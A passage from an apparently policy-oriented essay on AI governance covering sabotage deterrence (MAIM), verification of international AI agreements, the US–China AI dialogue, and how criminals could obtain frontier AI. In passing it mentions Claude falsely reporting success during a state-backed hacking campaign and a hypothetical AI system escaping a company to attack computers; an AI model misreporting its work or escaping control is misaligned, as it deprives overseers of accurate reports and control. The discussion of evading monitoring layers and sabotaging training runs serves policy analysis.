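The value of a hidden project also depends on what everyone else is doing. In Plan A, the audited projects keep growing, so 500,000 hidden H100e fall further behind in computing power. If countries shut down AI development completely and dismantled the chip industry, the same hidden chips could be the most powerful AI cluster in the world. Countries would therefore have to find nearly all covert projects under a complete halt, but could tolerate a small one under a slowdown.

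## What rival states can do about a project they suspect

A state that suspects a rival of secretly building general AI can try to overtake it, accept the risk, sabotage the project, or negotiate an agreement that each side can check. Sabotage and agreement both depend on what the state can find out. To sabotage the project, it has to know where the project is and roughly how close it is to success, and a mistake could start a conflict over an ordinary data centre. Inspectors can start with only a suspicion, but they usually need the other state's permission to look.

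### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can stop great powers from racing to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than general AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply.

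Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that tries to dominate others through AI threatens its rivals' survival, whether or not it keeps control of the AI.
2. Rivals can see the attempt while there is still time to act.
3. They can disable the project at a cost they can bear.
4. The state making the attempt believes that they would.
5. So it holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this standoff, so both governments need only recognise it, without long treaty negotiations. They argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence on the same grounds, since China would see the site from space and act before the project was finished.

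They describe increasingly severe attacks, from spying to war. The table's first two columns follow their account, and the third adds what an attacker would need to know.

| Step | Examples | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | How the project's software works and how to get into it |
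| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code | Which sites matter |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants | Where the sites are, and that the project is dangerous enough to justify an act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to unrelated targets | Enough to justify risking a general war |

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this knowledge. Let *v* be the chance that a suspected site really houses a bid for dominance, *q* the chance that such a project would do serious harm if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent the harm, *L* the size of the harm, and *C* the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

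$$v \times q \times s \times L > C.$$

Suppose *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6. A state that is certain its suspicion about the site is right should accept losses of up to 30 to stop the project. If it sees only a one-in-five chance of being right, it should accept no more than 6. Hiding a project's purpose therefore protects it even if rivals can see the building.

### Whether a bid for dominance would threaten rivals

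This premise depends on what advanced AI could do militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a defence that stops incoming missiles. Either would take away the ability to retaliate that protects a rival from nuclear attack. But people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, will see no such emergency.

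They also argue that a state which loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, so rivals have a reason to stop the project even if it would not give its owner military dominance. Only governments that take the danger seriously would act for this reason. President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026, though he added that its bad elements needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

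### Whether rivals would see it in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough that left few physical traces or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. Both errors are dangerous because a state won't respond to a project it has missed and may attack over one that doesn't exist.

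*Superintelligence Strategy* is too optimistic in claiming that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, because an unknown site is hard to find without permits or news reports that point to it. It makes a stronger case for espionage, arguing that one undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, that deterrence does not require perfect observation. That seems right for large companies with thousands of staff. A small military project with strict security, the kind rivals would most want to know about, would be harder to spy on.

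Rivals may also have too little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, the project would make ten months' worth of ordinary progress while a rival government spent one month confirming a report and choosing a response. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line states agree not to cross therefore has to be clearer and come earlier.

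Drawing the line earlier gives rivals more time, but it also forbids more ordinary work. American companies already say they are automating AI research. Either that counts as a bid for dominance, in which case China should already be sabotaging them, or someone has to define what would count.

### Whether sabotage would work

Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then built a larger secret programme. Outsiders learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

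In some ways, an AI project may recover from an attack faster than an enrichment plant would. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they might lose only a few days of computation if the cooling system were attacked, unless the attack also ruined chips that take months to replace. Once training is finished, destroying the data centre achieves little if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere. A rival state therefore has to attack before the project succeeds, when it is hardest to prove that the project is dangerous.

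Project leaders could also try to protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere throughout the construction. This is a good reply for a single giant site, but it is weaker for a project spread over several medium-sized sites, which could survive the loss of one.

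A state that is close behind may only need to delay its rival. If it is six months behind and can set its rival back by nine, one successful attack puts it in front. But the rival can do the same in return. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the result will be a stalemate, though that requires both sides to keep breaking into each other's systems even as both improve their security.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

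Governments have considered attacks of this kind and decided against them. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as *Superintelligence Strategy* itself mentions, but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Thirty years later the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor but chose to negotiate instead. States that did attack nuclear sites, such as Israel in Iraq in 1981 and the United States in Iran in 2025, attacked countries without nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese leader considering a strike on the other's data centres would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

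Cyberattacks look more credible because they risk less. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states develop more of them, and point out that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which would hide some kinds of sabotage. But an attack that looks like an ordinary failure does not deter anyone, because the victim has to know that an attack happened, and probably who did it, to expect another. To make the threat believable, the saboteur has to give up some of the secrecy that kept the risk low. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that each side's willingness to attack should be common knowledge while individual operations stay secret.

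MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state would be attacking first, over preparations whose purpose both sides can dispute, rather than responding to something obvious, such as incoming missiles.

Instead of holding back, a state that faces even a believable threat might hide its project, spread it out, or rush to finish before anyone notices. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to maintain the standoff. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would stay vulnerable. (The United States withdrew from that treaty 30 years later.) They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

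Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a description of why an open race for dominance would be dangerous than as a way to keep the peace by itself. If a nuclear-armed state hides its project well, rivals may not detect it in time or be able to threaten it credibly. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see the threat of attack partly as leverage, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its data centres only serve customers.

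### Why the race may defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar view of racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), but argue for cooperation. They start with what a supporter of racing has to believe, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that these assumptions make the race a bad idea:

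- A rival that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished, so the race could cause the war it was meant to win.
- A system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces could also overpower the people who built it, and a race leaves them little time to make sure that they can control it.
- If the state does keep control, the few people in charge could use the system against their own courts, legislature and voters.

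Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. The following payoffs to one state are invented to show the difference:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 6 | 2 |

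Racing alone is worth only 6 because of the risks of war, lost control and a seizure of power at home. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

$$10p > 6p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival fairly early, so the state that held back could resume its own work. Being cheated might then be worth 1.5 instead of 0, in which case holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Verification therefore makes each side more confident that the other is complying, and also reduces how much confidence each side needs to hold back.

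If a government thought that winning alone was worth 12, no amount of trust would make holding back better. Supporters of a race presumably think something like this, because they expect to control the system and doubt that China would attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who think superintelligence is all-powerful in war but easy to control. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, since a state might pursue that without frightening its rivals into war.

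### Checking without the suspected state's consent

In a trust dilemma, much depends on how well each side can check what the other is doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Scher works at MIRI, which drafted an agreement in 2025 that would stop the development of superintelligence by controlling chips and banning some research. His list concerns the research ban, though much of it would also suit a looser agreement. A few of the measures prevent cheating rather than detect it.

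States can use some of these methods without a rival's cooperation. Their intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit spies and look for unusual chip rentals or hiring. They can also read the scientific literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear work. Arms control treaties have often protected this kind of monitoring. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar monitoring equipment.

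Whistleblowers may be more valuable, because a worker inside a project can explain what the chips are for. Scher suggests offering them secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for them and their families. He models the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

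Under that model, other governments would have to pay the reward themselves, because nobody can easily collect a fine from a great power. They could afford a large one. A hidden site with the computing power of 500,000 H100s would cost about $19 billion, so even a $100 million reward would be about half a per cent of what the cheating state had spent. It would be harder to get the informant and their family out of a country that watches its scientists closely.

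Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers or buy chips for a secret project. These can catch private companies and academics, and might make researchers suspicious of real offers to join such a project. They are riskier against another state's programme, because that state would see them as espionage.

### Checking with consent

Most other methods need the suspected state's cooperation. The state can agree to them in advance by signing a treaty, and if it later refuses, the other members can draw conclusions from the refusal.

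Inspectors could interview researchers and officials about what they have worked on since the agreement began. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but its presence could frighten the researcher into silence. United Nations inspectors had this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war, when many scientists would not speak to them without a witness. Scher also proposes funding research on lie detection, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable.

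The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any facility it suspects in another member state. The other state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a retaliatory request to inspect its own secret sites.

The convention's timetable would also be too slow for software. The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the area they asked to see, and it could delete a model in a few minutes. Removing half a million chips in four and a half days would be much harder, so challenge inspections are better at finding a hidden data centre than at proving what it was running.

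Resident auditors would work full-time inside organisations capable of frontier research, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in 2026 and that the White House Accord includes. But they assess companies in their own country, usually for safety, and China has no reason to accept their word that an American company is keeping an international agreement. To reassure a rival state, the auditors would have to come from that state or from a joint body, and companies and security agencies would fear that they were spies.

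Scher proposes using AI to partly solve this problem. A program could read all of an organisation's code and report only whether the organisation broke the rules, so no foreign inspector would see trade secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar and call it speculative. Both sides would have to trust the program, and a determined cheat might deceive it or give it only harmless code to read.

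### Six layers of monitoring

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips to record network traffic or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people, and include whistleblower programmes.

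The devices do not have to check every calculation. Suppose they keep a complete record of what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation in 300 samples is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Several layers make cheating harder, but only if the cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the chance of escaping all six would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. A project that uses only undeclared chips avoids the three technical layers at once, because those chips have no device attached and nobody can demand a report from them. Its chance of escaping the other three would be 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

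Location checks could reduce this gap by showing which chips have gone missing. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Hendrycks and colleagues think that several such measurements could place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and that a software update could add the feature to existing chips. If a chip stopped replying, its owner would need to explain why. The checks would not cover chips without the feature, which could include any that a Chinese factory supplied directly to a secret site.

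### Research that needs few chips

An agreement that controls only large clusters would let researchers keep improving AI algorithms. Scher cites a 2025 study by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett, who estimated the computing power used to develop the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalent chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total.

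At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, eight H100s could do that in less than four days:

$$\frac{10^{21}}{8 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 310{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.6\ \text{days}.$$

A cluster of AI chips that draws about 7 kilowatts at the efficiency of a modern data centre, little more than some household heaters, would fall below MIRI's proposed registration limit of 16 H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

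The other innovations needed more than 8 H100e, and ideas that work in small tests often fail in large models. Researchers therefore still need a big cluster to learn which ideas are worth using. For this reason, Scher wants inspectors to review the training code on large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team that found a new method on a few chips would then risk detection if it used the world's main data centres to exploit it.

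The number of people who could do this research is also limited. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He guesses that criminalising the banned research would cut total effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress fell in proportion, a year's work at the old pace would take 10 to 100 years. He describes the figure as speculative.

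These estimates assume that AI research still needs human researchers. Once a model can do the research itself, anyone with its weights and enough chips can continue it in secret, without scientists whom an agency could watch or persuade to talk. An agreement reached before that point would therefore be much easier to verify.

### What exists now

The methods that need no consent are mostly familiar, but most ways to check what declared chips are doing without exposing secrets are still being researched.

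| Method | Does the suspected state have to agree? | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | No | Yes, if governments provide the money and protection |
| Signed statements from several employees | Yes | Yes, but weak against a capable cheat |
| Interviews | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Yes, by treaty | The rules exist for chemical weapons, but nobody has used them |
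| Resident auditors | Yes | Yes in nuclear power, only beginning in AI |
| AI review of code | Yes | Similar tools look for bugs, but nobody can yet prove they saw everything |
| Location checks on chips | Usually | The basic technology exists, but not as a system both sides trust |
| Monitoring what chips compute | Yes | No |
| Checking which data trained a model | Yes | No |
| Chips that run only approved models | Yes | No |

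Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor declared ones. It is encouraging that the methods best suited to finding secret projects are the ones ready now, but they give a state little assurance about the far larger number of chips in ordinary data centres. A government could also use better monitoring tools at home to watch its critics or suppress legitimate research.

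### Whether an agreement would hold

MIRI's draft agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, while *AI 2040: Plan A* would slow AI down and rely on audited data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would last, because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and each side would expect the other to carry on in secret. They conclude that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force.

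Verification answers only part of this objection, because governments still have to act on what inspectors find. North Korea is a discouraging example. In 1992 international inspectors found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. The next year North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors found the mismatch.

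AI would probably allow much less time, and the largest danger might be a state openly taking over chips that inspectors already monitor. Suppose a state in Plan A's world of 200 million H100e holds a quarter of the chips in audited data centres on its own territory. If it expels the inspectors and uses the chips as it likes, it has 50 million H100e, a hundred times as many as the covert project in the scenario. Everyone would know within hours, but that alone would not stop it. One remedy is to give other members a way to disable the chips, such as the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Another is to keep AI capabilities low enough during the agreement that a state that breaks the agreement would still need many months to do anything decisive.

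Supporters of an agreement can reply that it only has to be better than the alternatives. A state that cheats under Plan A starts with a small share of the world's computing power and risks discovery, whereas in an open race nobody needs to cheat. If both governments fear losing control of superintelligence, the agreement needs less enforcement, because neither wants to build what it bans. If one of them thinks it could win safely, good inspections will mostly help the other learn when the agreement has failed.

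The critics' objection about algorithms is stronger, because it means an agreement might hold for five years but fail in the fifteenth. That is a reason to improve verification and safety research while it holds, and to avoid any plan that needs the agreement to last indefinitely.

Sabotage and agreements work better together than alone. Inspections make states less likely to attack a harmless data centre, and the possibility of an attack gives states a reason to admit inspectors and stay in the agreement. But a government could also use inspections to choose its targets.

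### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development or to inspect each other's projects. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

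Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as being about the risks and benefits of AI, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

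An incident channel could prevent some of the mistakes that make sabotage dangerous. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also wanted the two governments to use the talks to share good practice in testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control. But by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

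Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which actions count as major. The new understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply with it and still race to build general AI.

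The two presidents' positions on wider rules are unclear. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations. When Xi praised openness in July, he did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

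Meanwhile the United States is tightening its chip controls. In the week of the summit the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China may still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few because it is developing its own chips. The controls may slow Chinese developers, but they could make a later agreement harder to verify, because American suppliers will have fewer records of the chips China uses.

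The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest next step that wouldn't require inspectors would be to decide who answers the incident channel and what they have to report.

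## Criminals, terrorists and other outsiders

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind a ransomware gang or a terrorist group. Such a group might build general AI before anyone else, though it would need the resources of a frontier developer. It might also obtain general AI after a company or a state has built it, possibly just by downloading it.

### Whether criminals could be first

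A training run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion in chip rental. A few groups have had roughly that much money. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly had assets of around $1 billion in the 1990s. But a single run would use all or nearly all of either sum.

Spending the money unnoticed would be harder still. The run would need the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, more than a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2, and a cloud company would want to know who was renting that much. Criminals already hijack cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, but mining, unlike training, works on scattered chips because each chip can work alone.

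The group would also need many specialists, who can earn very large salaries in legal jobs. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists and killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

With present methods, a criminal group is very unlikely to build general AI first. A method that needed only a few hundred chips would change this, but a company or university would probably find it first, since far more of their people are looking. Trying to be first would also make little sense for a gang that wants a better tool, because it can wait for someone to publish one. State-backed hackers differ because the state behind them could run its own project.

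### Ways to obtain it later

Once general AI exists, outsiders could obtain it, or something close to it, in five ways:

| Route | What the outsider gets | What it takes | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download open weights | The whole model | Enough chips to run it | No |
| Steal weights | The whole model | A break-in or a helpful insider, and chips | No |
| Copy a model through its outputs | An imitation, usually weaker | Many questions, another model to train, and chips | The developer can block further questions but cannot recall the copy |
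| Misuse a hosted model | Whatever the safeguards let through | An account | Yes |
| Train a model independently | A model of the outsider's own | Chips and expertise, though less of both each year | No |

### How far behind open models are

Downloading a model is the easiest route for these groups, so their access to a capability depends largely on how soon it appears in an open-weight model. The four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated between closed and open models is an average for January to May 2026. For each day, its analysts took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it has to score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months.

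The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Its index also leaves out unreleased models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. Hosting may explain part of the difference between public and private results, since private testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

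For criminals, the most relevant measurements are of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the narrow tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a five-month-old model on the tasks, but on one of the networks it did worse than a weaker closed model released seven months before it.

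Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* cites a Lyptus Research study that puts the lag at about 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its hacking index, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) took AISI's result as a sign that it is. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability rose from three months to four, and its October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, although all these estimates put the gap below a year.

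A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in capability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. One test asked models to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest closed models reached 28.5.

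But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights. An unreliable model can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be

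$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 90\%.$$

AISI estimated that an attempt of this kind cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and deliberately included a route through the system. Ten attempts, with one success, are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

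These lags may be longer for general AI, because automated research could widen the leader's advantage and open developers might decide not to publish a model that powerful. But if competition stayed as close as it is now, criminals could have general AI within a year after it is first developed.

### Stealing the weights

If developers stopped publishing their best models, thieves would have more reason to steal them. RAND (2024) defined the five security levels that many companies and researchers now use. Each level describes the attackers that a system should probably be able to stop:

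| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | One capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Well-known criminal hacking groups and well-resourced terrorists belong at SL3. Their $1 million budget would be a thousandth of the cost of a $1 billion training run, so stealing a model would be far cheaper than training one, even if most attempts failed.

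Companies do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI data centre security, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. That is one person's guess and may be out of date. If it is right, a serious criminal group would have had a reasonable chance of stealing weights from some of these developers.

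Anthropic aimed somewhat higher. Its policy at the time, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was to be "highly protected" against most attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The policy covered state-sponsored attackers only if they used broad, untargeted methods. The paper objects that Anthropic gave no number for how well its protection had to work, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own standard.

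RAND's most urgent recommendations to developers in 2024 were fairly ordinary security measures, such as keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to attempt realistic break-ins. RAND also suggested limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take about half an hour at 1 gigabyte a second but 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which would give the company far longer to notice the theft.

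Stopping the most capable states is much harder. RAND thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from them, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore starts with requirements for things companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. A company that expects to build general AI in 2028 can't leave these until the model is finished.

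A state that stole a model would not automatically pass it to criminals, because sharing it would cost the state its advantage. Weights may be more likely to reach the public through careless handling, and two models have leaked without an elaborate break-in. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model in early 2024.

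Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them, and the experts consulted for it worried most about theft through people. An employee can give away a method in a short conversation, whereas a terabyte of weights has to be copied as files. Rival companies and states gain the most from stolen methods. A criminal group would still have to find the chips to use them.

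### Copying a model through its outputs

An outsider can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary heavy use.

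Distillation tends to reproduce what the stronger model does often and without refusing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises this as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The explanation is not established, but it is plausible because closed models refuse many advanced hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy.

Few criminals would distil a model themselves, since they would need a capable model to start from and could simply use that. Distillation matters to them mainly because a company may distil a closed model and publish the result. Nobody could then monitor the use of a capability that the closed model's developer had been able to monitor.

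### Misuse of hosted models

Most known misuse of AI models happens through ordinary accounts. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic called the hackers GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring them. The hackers disguised their purpose, used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Claude automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operations. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude sometimes falsely reported success.

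Criminals have used the same tools. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon thought the attackers had limited skills and noted that they moved on when they met good defences. The same month, the security company Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal a large amount of Mexican government data.

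All of these groups used AI, but none developed a frontier model. These cases are evidence that criminals will adopt a useful model quickly and that it can let a few people do the work of a larger team, but they are not evidence that criminals could build general AI. The attack on Hugging Face does not count as misuse, because no outsider directed OpenAI's agents.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic could find GTG-1002 because it could examine the group's conversations with Claude. It could then close the accounts. A criminal running an open model on private computers leaves no such record with a developer, so the shortage of documented cases involving open models doesn't show that criminals avoid them.

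### Why old capabilities become cheap

Even if nobody published or leaked weights, outsiders could eventually train their own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year. The figure is uncertain, and some estimates based on more recent models put the yearly gain at more than tenfold.

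The catch-up calculation for covert projects also works for falling costs. With a threefold gain each year, a $1 billion training cost falls a hundredfold, to $10 million, in

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}.$$

The table gives the times for larger gains and for a fall to $1 million:

| Annual gain in efficiency | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
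|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.5 |

A rich criminal group could afford the training run at $10 million. At $1 million, the run would cost no more than RAND's example of a serious hacking operation. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait. If each dollar also bought 30 per cent more computing power every year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the threefold case would reach $10 million in 3.4 years. Failed attempts and a shortage of skilled people would lengthen the wait, and some efficient methods may work only on a large scale.

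By the time the old model costs $10 million to train, a company that still spends $1 billion gets 100 times as much effective computing power as it did before, so the criminal group is still far behind the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus remains dangerous even when a company has a better one, unless defences have improved enough to cope with what the old model can do.

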